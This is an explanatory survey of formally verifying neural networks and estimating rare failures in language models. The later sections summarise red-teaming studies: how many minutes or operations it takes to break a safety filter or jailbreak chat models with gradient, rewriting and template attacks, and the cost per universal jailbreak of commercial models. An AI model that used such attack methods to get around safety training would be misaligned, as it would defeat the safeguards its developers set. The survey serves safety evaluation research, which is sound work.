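The easiest networks to reason about consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so if we knew which units were active, we could describe the whole network with linear equations.

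To check a property, a verifier combines the network's equations, limits on the inputs, and the negation of the property into a set of constraints. For example, it might look for values at which another aircraft is directly ahead and the network advises keeping course. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the property holds for every input within the limits. Any values that do satisfy them are a counterexample.

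When the state of every unit is known, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can usually determine quickly whether a failure exists. But 300 units have 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of states, too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Reluplex puts off setting each unit as active or inactive for as long as it can. It starts with trial values that may break some constraints, including the link between a unit's sum and its output, and repairs the violations one by one. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. It also keeps narrowing the range of each value, so it doesn't need to split on a unit whose sum must be positive. Splitting on about 10%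 of the units often settled the states of all the others.

### Proofs about aircraft advice

Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. The 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", which means keep course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

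Engineers had tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, that many random encounters would only bound the failure probability at 2 in a million. The table shows some of the properties that Reluplex checked instead.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead (first version) | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
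| The same (second version) | 42 | proved for all | 3 hours |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| "Strong right" if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | no answer | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if the vertical separation is large | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

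The counterexample was an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Another property turned out to be badly chosen. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A proof that the networks satisfied a badly chosen property would also have been valid but unhelpful.

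The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the region. For one input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in each value would alter the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

Each of these proofs covers one network's advice for every input in a stated region. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because the constraints don't model how aircraft move or how their operators respond. The near-collisions that stress testing found in ACAS X involved delayed reactions and conflicting messages among three aircraft, so no proof about a single network's advice could rule them out. Reluplex also rounds its calculations to save time. It checks that the rounding errors stay small, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

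### Bounding what a network can output

Most current verifiers calculate bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its output is their sum, and we want to prove that this never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method computes a range for each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out a sum above 1.5. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the ranges don't record that both units depend on the same x.

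Branching on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so their sum is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. These cases cover every x, so the property holds.

A better kind of bound can make branching unnecessary. Instead of a number, the verifier places a straight line above each unit's output:

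ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the limit is 1. In larger networks the lines fit less closely, so the verifier still has to branch when the bounds are inconclusive, and the number of branches can grow exponentially.

The best tools in the 2026 verification competition combine linear bounds with branching and run on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including some that had originally taken days or had never finished.

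The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 weights each. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of 200 problems on CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, within 100 seconds each. The organisers of that test had removed the easiest problems. These classifiers are still small compared with those that lead the robustness rankings. One CIFAR-10 classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has 79 million weights.

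The number of weights in a network is only a rough guide to how hard a proof will be. A proof is hard when many units could be either active or inactive within the region of inputs it covers. The competition's largest network has 138 million weights, but some of the problems that use it let only one pixel change. The competition's vision transformers have about 70,000 weights, because their designers kept them small to make proofs feasible.

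### Whether to trust the verifier

Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, and three other tools had more than 50 each. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems and had none. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

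Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed until another tool finds a counterexample. Some of the competition's problems therefore contain hidden failures that standard attacks are unlikely to find. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding causes another difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds every step when it runs the network. If an output is very close to the limit, the same input can pass on one computer and fail on another. The organisers run all counterexamples on a fixed version of the software, which makes their decisions repeatable but does not remove the ambiguity.

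### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the allowed budget changes the label. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

The competition included several classifiers trained to make such proofs easier. Their developer describes them as state of the art and tried to verify each on 10,000 pictures, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per picture. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 categories.

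| Classifier | Budget (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8, the certified accuracy is 35.49%, compared with 73.71% under attack for the best classifier on RobustBench. Most of this gap exists because the training that makes proofs possible produced a less robust classifier. The verifier left only 1.34% of the pictures undecided, so the certified classifier's true robust accuracy is at most about 37%. The classifier also gets 43% of unperturbed pictures wrong.

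At the smaller budget, the unfinished proofs matter more. The standard classifier's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide classifier's lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell which is more robust.

Each of these proofs covers the inputs close to one test picture. A new picture needs a new proof, and nobody knows its correct label in advance. The verifier can then show that small changes to the picture won't alter the classifier's answer, but not that the answer is right.

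### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing, described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), makes no assumptions about the network's structure, so it also works for networks too large for these verifiers. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

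Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and the two labels get 90% and 10% of the votes, R is 0.64.

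With two labels, the formula is fairly easy to derive. If an adversary moves the picture by a distance d, then among classifiers with the same pA, the one that loses the most "cat" votes has a flat boundary between its labels, at right angles to the move. Its share of "cat" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This share stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB is 1 − pA. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

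In practice, nobody knows pA exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample of votes. This restricts the radius even if the vote is unanimous. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label and we accept a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. The lower limit on pA is then

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.99993), or about 3.8σ. This is the rule of three with 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, which allows up to 6.9/n dissenting votes instead of 3/n. A million unanimous votes would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

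More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet results, with the best σ they found for each radius.

| Radius | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

These figures come from 500 pictures, so the 49% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

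The results are not directly comparable with those on RobustBench, which limits the change to each colour value separately. On ImageNet, an adversary there may change all 150,528 values by 4 out of 255, a total distance of 6.1. Smoothing with 100,000 votes would need a σ of at least 1.6 to certify a radius that large, even if every vote were unanimous. A radius of 1 allows a change of 8 out of 255 in about 1,000 values.

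The certificate applies only to the voting system, so a developer who deploys the network alone has no guarantee. Voting also takes time. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds. The system gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000. An adversary may be able to cause more of these refusals, even with changes smaller than the certified radius.

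### Estimating what share of a region fails

Many networks fail on at least one input in a region, so it may be more useful to know what share of the region fails than whether any failure exists. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate this share in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* as the probability p that the network fails on an input drawn from a distribution over the region, usually a uniform one.

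They use multi-level splitting, a method from the 1950s that replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. It needs a score that shows how close an input is to failure. For a classifier, the score is the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the correct one, so the classifier fails when the score reaches zero. The search then works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the distribution and calculate their scores.
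2. Set a threshold that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the threshold.
4. Set a higher threshold in the same way, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimate of p is the product of the share that survived each round and the share of the final set that fails. If 10% survive each of eight rounds and 30% of the final set fail, then p is about 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or 3 in a billion.

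A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs to find with random testing, but only one more round with splitting. Webb and colleagues typically moved each input 1,000 times per round, so a round takes about ten million runs of the network. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore take about 200 million runs, while random testing would need 10²⁰ runs on average to find one failure.

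One experiment compared splitting with random testing on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already settled 500 properties of this network and found 172 of them false. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Random testing found no counterexample to eight of them after ten billion samples per property. By the rule of three, this result implies with 95% confidence that each of the eight fails on fewer than 3 in 10 billion inputs.

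The share of failures can also reveal trends that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a classifier of handwritten digits while it trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training also made it more robust to changes of 0.2, but the share of failures from changes of 0.3 began to rise after about 20 passes through the data.

Splitting works if the score rises gradually towards a failure. Suppose a failure takes up one billionth of the region and every input around it gets a very low score. The first 10,000 inputs have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. If they miss, the method discards the low-scoring inputs around the failure. It then concentrates on places where the scores are higher, even if these contain no failures, so each round makes the failure harder to reach.

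Webb and colleagues set a minimum estimate, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment, so that the method eventually stops if it finds no failures. If the estimate falls below this minimum, the method returns zero. In the example, it would return zero although the true failure probability is one in a billion, so a result of zero does not show that the true probability is below the minimum.

Splitting doesn't provide a certificate. Cohen and colleagues decided not to use it to count votes because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee. In theory, its estimates are correct on average, but only if the random moves explore every part of the region above each threshold. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the estimates are also biased if the tester samples from a distribution that differs from the real one.

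Testers can also use splitting on whole policies if the simulator gives a continuous score, such as the smallest distance between two cars. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that Norden and colleagues estimated failure probabilities for driving policies this way.

### Certifying whole episodes

A proof about a single action covers only one step of an episode. Ahmed used randomised smoothing to measure how stable the warehouse robots' actions were. The resulting certificates apply to a policy that votes over noisy copies of each observation, but the robots used a policy without voting, so Ahmed treats the certificates only as a check on the training.

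Single-step certificates can sometimes be combined to cover a whole episode. If the environment is deterministic and an adversary cannot change any action along the normal path, the episode stays the same. But this requires a large enough certified radius at every step. Suppose 99% of decisions have one, independently. The chance that every decision is certified over 100 steps is then 37% for one robot and under 2% for four. After a single uncertified step, the robots may reach situations that none of the certificates cover.

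The radius also has to match the adversary's budget. Each robot observes 75 values, and Ahmed's strongest attacks could change all of them by 0.2. A certificate would need a radius of at least 1.7 to cover these attacks.

Bound propagation can follow a policy through several steps, but its bounds tend to loosen. Suppose a car starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and its policy halves the distance at every step. After ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre. A verifier that uses simple ranges calculates that the position is between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5. It doesn't record that the correction always points towards the centre, so its bound on the distance grows to 1.5 metres after one step and about 58 metres after ten.

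Linear bounds avoid this error because they express the correction as a function of the position. They still leave a small error wherever the policy or vehicle is nonlinear, and each step starts from the enlarged region from the previous step. If deviations grow by 10% per step, an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 14 metres after 100 steps. Branching also gets harder, since a policy with 300 ReLUs has 3,000 possible splits over ten steps.

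Another approach avoids following the episode at all. The verifier considers a set of states and proves two things about it:

- no state in the set is a failure, and
- from any state in the set, the policy's next action leads to another state in the set.

If both are true, a policy that starts in the set never fails, however long the episode lasts. The proof covers only one step, so the bounds don't loosen over many steps. The difficulty is finding a suitable set, which researchers usually describe with a second neural network trained for the purpose.

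The competition included 12 problems of this kind, from control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved them all, with six proofs and six counterexamples. These networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 weights. A camera image has thousands of variables instead of six, and a verifier for a policy that acts on images would also need a model of which images each state can produce.

Even a complete proof depends on the equations used to describe how the system moves. In another set of problems, researchers try to prove that a policy will bring a simulated drone to a stable position. The proof uses a function that must decrease at every step, much as a ball loses height while it rolls to the bottom of a bowl. To make the proof easier, the researchers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A successful proof therefore applies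 to that network, and the real drone could still behave differently.

A verifier can allow for such differences by requiring the second condition to hold even if the next state is off by some margin. A suitable set is then harder to find, and someone still has to fly the real drone to check that it stays within the margin. By the rule of three, these test flights can only put an upper bound on how often the drone exceeds it.

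## Pricing and estimating rare failures in language models

Verifiers can prove properties of networks that steer aircraft or classify small images, but large language models have far too many weights for these tools. Nobody can write "this sentence describes a character being injured" as a set of constraints either. Researchers therefore measure how much effort it takes to make a language model fail, or estimate how often it fails.

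### Minutes of paid work

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured the working time needed to find a failure. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they built a filter for a language model that reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. The filter, a smaller language model, estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury to a character, and blocks the sentence if the estimate exceeds about 0.2%. A failure is an injury that gets past the filter. The 0.2% limit also blocks about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the larger model can keep writing until a sentence passes, and human raters found the results almost as good as unfiltered text.

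The team then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, paid workers wrote examples by hand that fooled the filter. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, workers used a search tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's estimate and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new filter on all the examples so far.

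The table shows the average time a worker took to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original filter | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a worker took to break the filter, both with and without the tool. But a worker with the tool broke the final filter in 26 minutes, not much longer than a worker without it took to break the original, so one fairly simple tool cancelled most of the protection that the three rounds of training had added.

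Random testing showed no difference between the original and final filters. The team drew about 100,000 ordinary story continuations, of which people labelled 2,447 as injurious, and each filter missed two of these. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a severalfold improvement could have gone unnoticed. Finding one miss this way means reading about 50,000 continuations, which takes about 140 hours at ten seconds each, compared with 13 minutes for a worker with the tool.

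### What the doubling was worth

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler wrote that the team had hoped for a filter with no failures they could find, had fallen well short, and had at first described the results too positively. After publication, a colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence that the filter wrongly let through. A character plainly dies in the sentence, but the filter put the probability of injury at 0.10%.

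The paid workers had mostly found much milder failures. They were told to push the filter's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a vague allusion to violence the day before. The 26 minutes is therefore the time it took to find an ambiguous failure. The 40 minutes comes from a single success by someone who knew the system well, so it isn't a reliable average for clear failures.

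Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to recognise text made with the tool. Many workers had found a simple tactic and repeated it, and the team updated the filter only once while collecting these examples. A filter that learns to spot a few tactics slows down people who use them, but it isn't safer in general. KataGo's defences similarly stopped known rings but missed new ones.

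The final filter caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, and the examples that fooled it usually fooled the earlier versions too. This is some evidence that adversarial training improved the filter more broadly, removing some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

The filter could also fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes even without adversarial training. Ziegler therefore proposed that later experiments use failures that require skill, so that a model that avoids them has learned to do so and isn't merely incapable of them.

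### Counting the attacker's computation

The time workers take to find a failure depends on who they are and how the experimenters instruct them. Computation is easier to compare. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation it takes to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a chat model carry out a harmful request it would normally refuse.

Most studies report the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. This measure gives the same score to a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth. It also does not account for computation, although one attempt may need many times as much as another.

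Let R(λ) be the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded within λ attempts, and C(λ) the average number of arithmetic operations it has used per request by then. Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve, which the researchers summarise in two ways:

- compute to risk τ = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ τ,
- average efficiency = (area under the curve) / (largest C on the curve).

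As defined, average efficiency is the mean height of the curve, which is between 0 and 1. But the published values are in risk per trillion operations, so the researchers seem to have divided by the amount of computation a second time.

Of the three attacks tested, one uses the model's gradients, one has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal, and one applies ready-made templates. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, for models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

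| Model | Gradients | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while the template attack takes less than three times as much. An attacker who is free to choose will use templates, so breaking the largest model takes 23 trillion operations rather than 400 trillion.

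Extra safety training made the two attacks in ordinary language somewhat more expensive. But it raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67% of requests, probably because the training had used only attacks in ordinary language. The cost of breaking the safety-trained model with templates varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, so a reader who sees only the average could miss a poorly protected area.

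"Not reached" means only that the attack had not succeeded on half of the requests after ten attempts. None of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, so the true effort required may be lower. Even the measured effort is small in practice. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the gradient attack took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, an average of at most three minutes per request. A 20-fold increase in effort offers little protection if the attack still takes only minutes.

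### Expected dollars to a failure

Attackers who use a commercial model pay for each query, so testers can express the cost of an attack in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) did this for the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. The paper comes from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and its authors include Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who had also worked on the attacks on KataGo.

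A failure here is a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers randomly combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 candidates, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The researchers tried each candidate on eight requests per area and tested only the promising ones further.

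Their cost formula describes an attacker who works through the candidates in the same way, with a quick screen followed by a longer test, and stops at the first one that passes both:

cost = c × (K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)) × (n / W) × D.

Here c is the price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen. K₁ is the number of requests in the screen (8), and K₂ is the number needed to confirm that a candidate is reliable (103). The next factor, n/W, is the number of candidates divided by the number expected to pass both tests, which gives the average number the attacker has to try. D is 1 if the successful candidates are all different and larger if many are variations on one idea.

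Suppose an attempt costs 3 cents, 5% of candidates pass the screen, and 20 of 1,000 should pass both tests. The attacker then tries 50 candidates on average, at about 13 attempts each, and pays about $19. If D is 2, the cost doubles to $38.

Among the random candidates, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dividing the money spent by the number found gives $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The formula gives higher estimates, $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreaks. The costs depend heavily on the assumed attacker, rising to between $719 and $6,200 for one who skips the screen, though the ranking of the models stays the same.

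No candidate was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any area, so W is practically zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead set W to about 3, the upper limit from the rule of three at 95% confidence, which gives a cost of more than $14,200.

The report interprets this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, which is too strong because the limit applies to the average cost of a random search through this collection of candidates. Even if exactly 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker would have about a one in four chance of finding one among the first 100. The report also gives the same $14,200 for every model and area without a success, although its formula includes each model's price per attempt. The figure evidently depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the safeguards.

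Other searches can be far more efficient than the random search. The experienced tester's candidates included 385 universal jailbreaks out of 500 for Grok, 12 times the random search's share, and 231 out of 500 for Gemini, 26 times its share. The researchers also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which they say can be especially effective against the most robust models. However, the cost estimates assume that the attacker already has the researchers' tools, and an attacker who has to build them would pay more.

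The biology results call for particular caution because the automatic judge used to identify harmful answers missed a third of those in biology when checked against human labels. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would appear to work only about 67% of the time and would usually fall short of the required 75%. The judge's errors may therefore partly explain why no universal jailbreaks were found for Grok and Gemini in biology.

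### Outputs too rare to sample

None of these costs measures how often a model fails for ordinary users. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies that question in a setting simple enough to check the answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and in these experiments always outputs the highest-scoring one. Wu and Hilton choose a target token and estimate the probability that the model outputs it when the input is random, such as a string of English words in no particular order.

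The researchers used three small models with one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities of rare outputs, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions, then selected target outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,000 runs, so few that random testing would probably not produce a target output even once.

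One approach is importance sampling, which samples more often from inputs that favour the target. A simple version raises the probability of each input token according to how much it tends to raise the target's score. This works badly if the tokens matter only in combination, for instance if the target appears only when the last two input tokens are the same. A second version therefore makes random changes to whole inputs and tends to keep the changes that raise the score.

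The other approach records the network's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the scores, and extrapolates from them, so it needs no failing input. Suppose the target appears only when two internal quantities are both unusually large, and each is large for one input in 1,000. If they are independent, both are large for one input in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs will almost certainly contain no such case, but the first quantity will be large for about ten of the inputs and the second for about ten others. Combining every recorded value of the first with every recorded value of the second gives 100 million artificial cases, of which about 100 produce the target, matching the correct rate of one in a million.

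This method fails when the quantities aren't independent. Parulekar and Liu point out that the method only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition, and that language models sometimes have extreme activations. In their tests, the method mainly overestimated the rarest probabilities.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were better than random testing. But importance sampling can only count failures it finds, and for the rarest targets it often finds none and estimates zero. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might still work when failing inputs are too hard to find.

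### From a small test to a large deployment

Real users don't send strings of random words, and nobody can write down the distribution of their queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) instead extrapolates from a sample of realistic queries to the much larger number that a model will receive after release.

One way to estimate rare failures uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, an ordinary test that runs the query once will almost certainly miss the behaviour. But the elicitation probabilities in a small test may follow a pattern that can be used to predict the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries.

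Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, of which 100 have an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, ten above 1 in 100,000 and one above 1 in 10,000. The number of queries above a threshold falls tenfold each time the threshold rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of a million queries will have an elicitation probability of about 10%, and the behaviour will quite likely occur in a deployment of that size. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes when such extrapolation is reasonable.

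The forecast fails if the worst queries in deployment are of a kind missing from the test. If none of the 1,000 test queries is a jailbreak, for example, the pattern among them probably won't predict how the model responds to one. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones, and suggest drawing tests from earlier usage or a small trial release. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, so a developer can update the forecast and stop before the behaviour becomes likely.

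A forecast also needs an elicitation probability for every query in the test, and these probabilities may be too small to measure by repeated sampling. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), the forecasting study had to use hand-made substitutes for them.

### Sampling from a copy that fails more often

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a query a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

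An automatic judge labeled answers as harmful or harmless, and with so many answers per request, even a very low error rate matters. If the judge mislabeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if none did. Some of the increase could therefore come from the judge's errors.

Sampling every query 10,000 times takes too much computation for routine tests. Angell and colleagues instead make an altered copy of the model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with unsafe answers. They sample answers from the copy and correct for the change with importance sampling, weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

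Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of these is 1,000 times as probable under the copy as under the original. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 0.001. Their sum is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original. If the tester had drawn 500 answers from the original instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

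In their experiments, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing. They checked the estimates against 10,000 samples per query. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a set that size contains only one harmful answer on average, so the check is weak for the rarest cases.

They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

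*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the copy's weights instead of its activations. The method trains the copy towards the rare event using a continuous signal that shows when it is getting closer, so it doesn't need examples of the event. A penalty keeps the copy from moving too far from the original.

This penalty is necessary because small differences compound over a long text. If the copy makes each of 100 tokens 5% less probable than the original does, it makes the whole text about 170 times less probable. If the copy still produces that text, the text counts about 170 times in the estimate and can distort it.

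Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, in models with up to 2.6 billion weights. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random testing, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 1 in a billion from 1 in a million.

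### Reversing a safety fine-tune

A developer often has two versions of a model, one from before and one from after safety training. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between them to make failures more common. For each possible next token, they calculate

log p_α = log p_before + α(log p_before − log p_after) + a constant,

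where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With α = −1 this is the safety-trained model and with α = 0 the earlier one. Values above zero go further in the unsafe direction. If safety training reduced the probability of a bad token from 1% to 0.1%, for example, setting α to 1 raises it to about 9%.

In one of their tests, a model has to write code that compares two secret passwords. The obvious comparison is a failure, because the time it takes can reveal part of the secret. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12%. To get from there to the safety-trained model, the researchers assume that the logarithm of the failure probability P changes steadily with α:

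P(β) = P(α) × e^(s(β − α)).

The slope s can be estimated from the same 1,024 runs. It equals the average rate at which the log probabilities of the failing answers change with α, which can be calculated from the token probabilities of the two models. If s were 1.7, the failure probability at α = −1 would be about 1 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in s would change this result by a factor of three.

In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the value measured by random testing. The method needed about 1,000 labelled runs to estimate failure probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000, while random testing can take hundreds of thousands. It requires the full token probabilities of both versions, so an outsider who can only query a commercial model can't use it.

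### When the copy fails differently

All these methods work best when the copy fails in the same ways as the original, only more often. Otherwise the estimates can be falsely reassuring, as they can with a bad failure predictor for the humanoid. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and 10% of its failures come from one kind of mistake and 90% from another. The altered copy makes the first mistake 10% of the time but makes the second no more often than the original does. In about 96% of tests with 500 samples, the tester sees only the first kind and estimates the failure probability at 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low.

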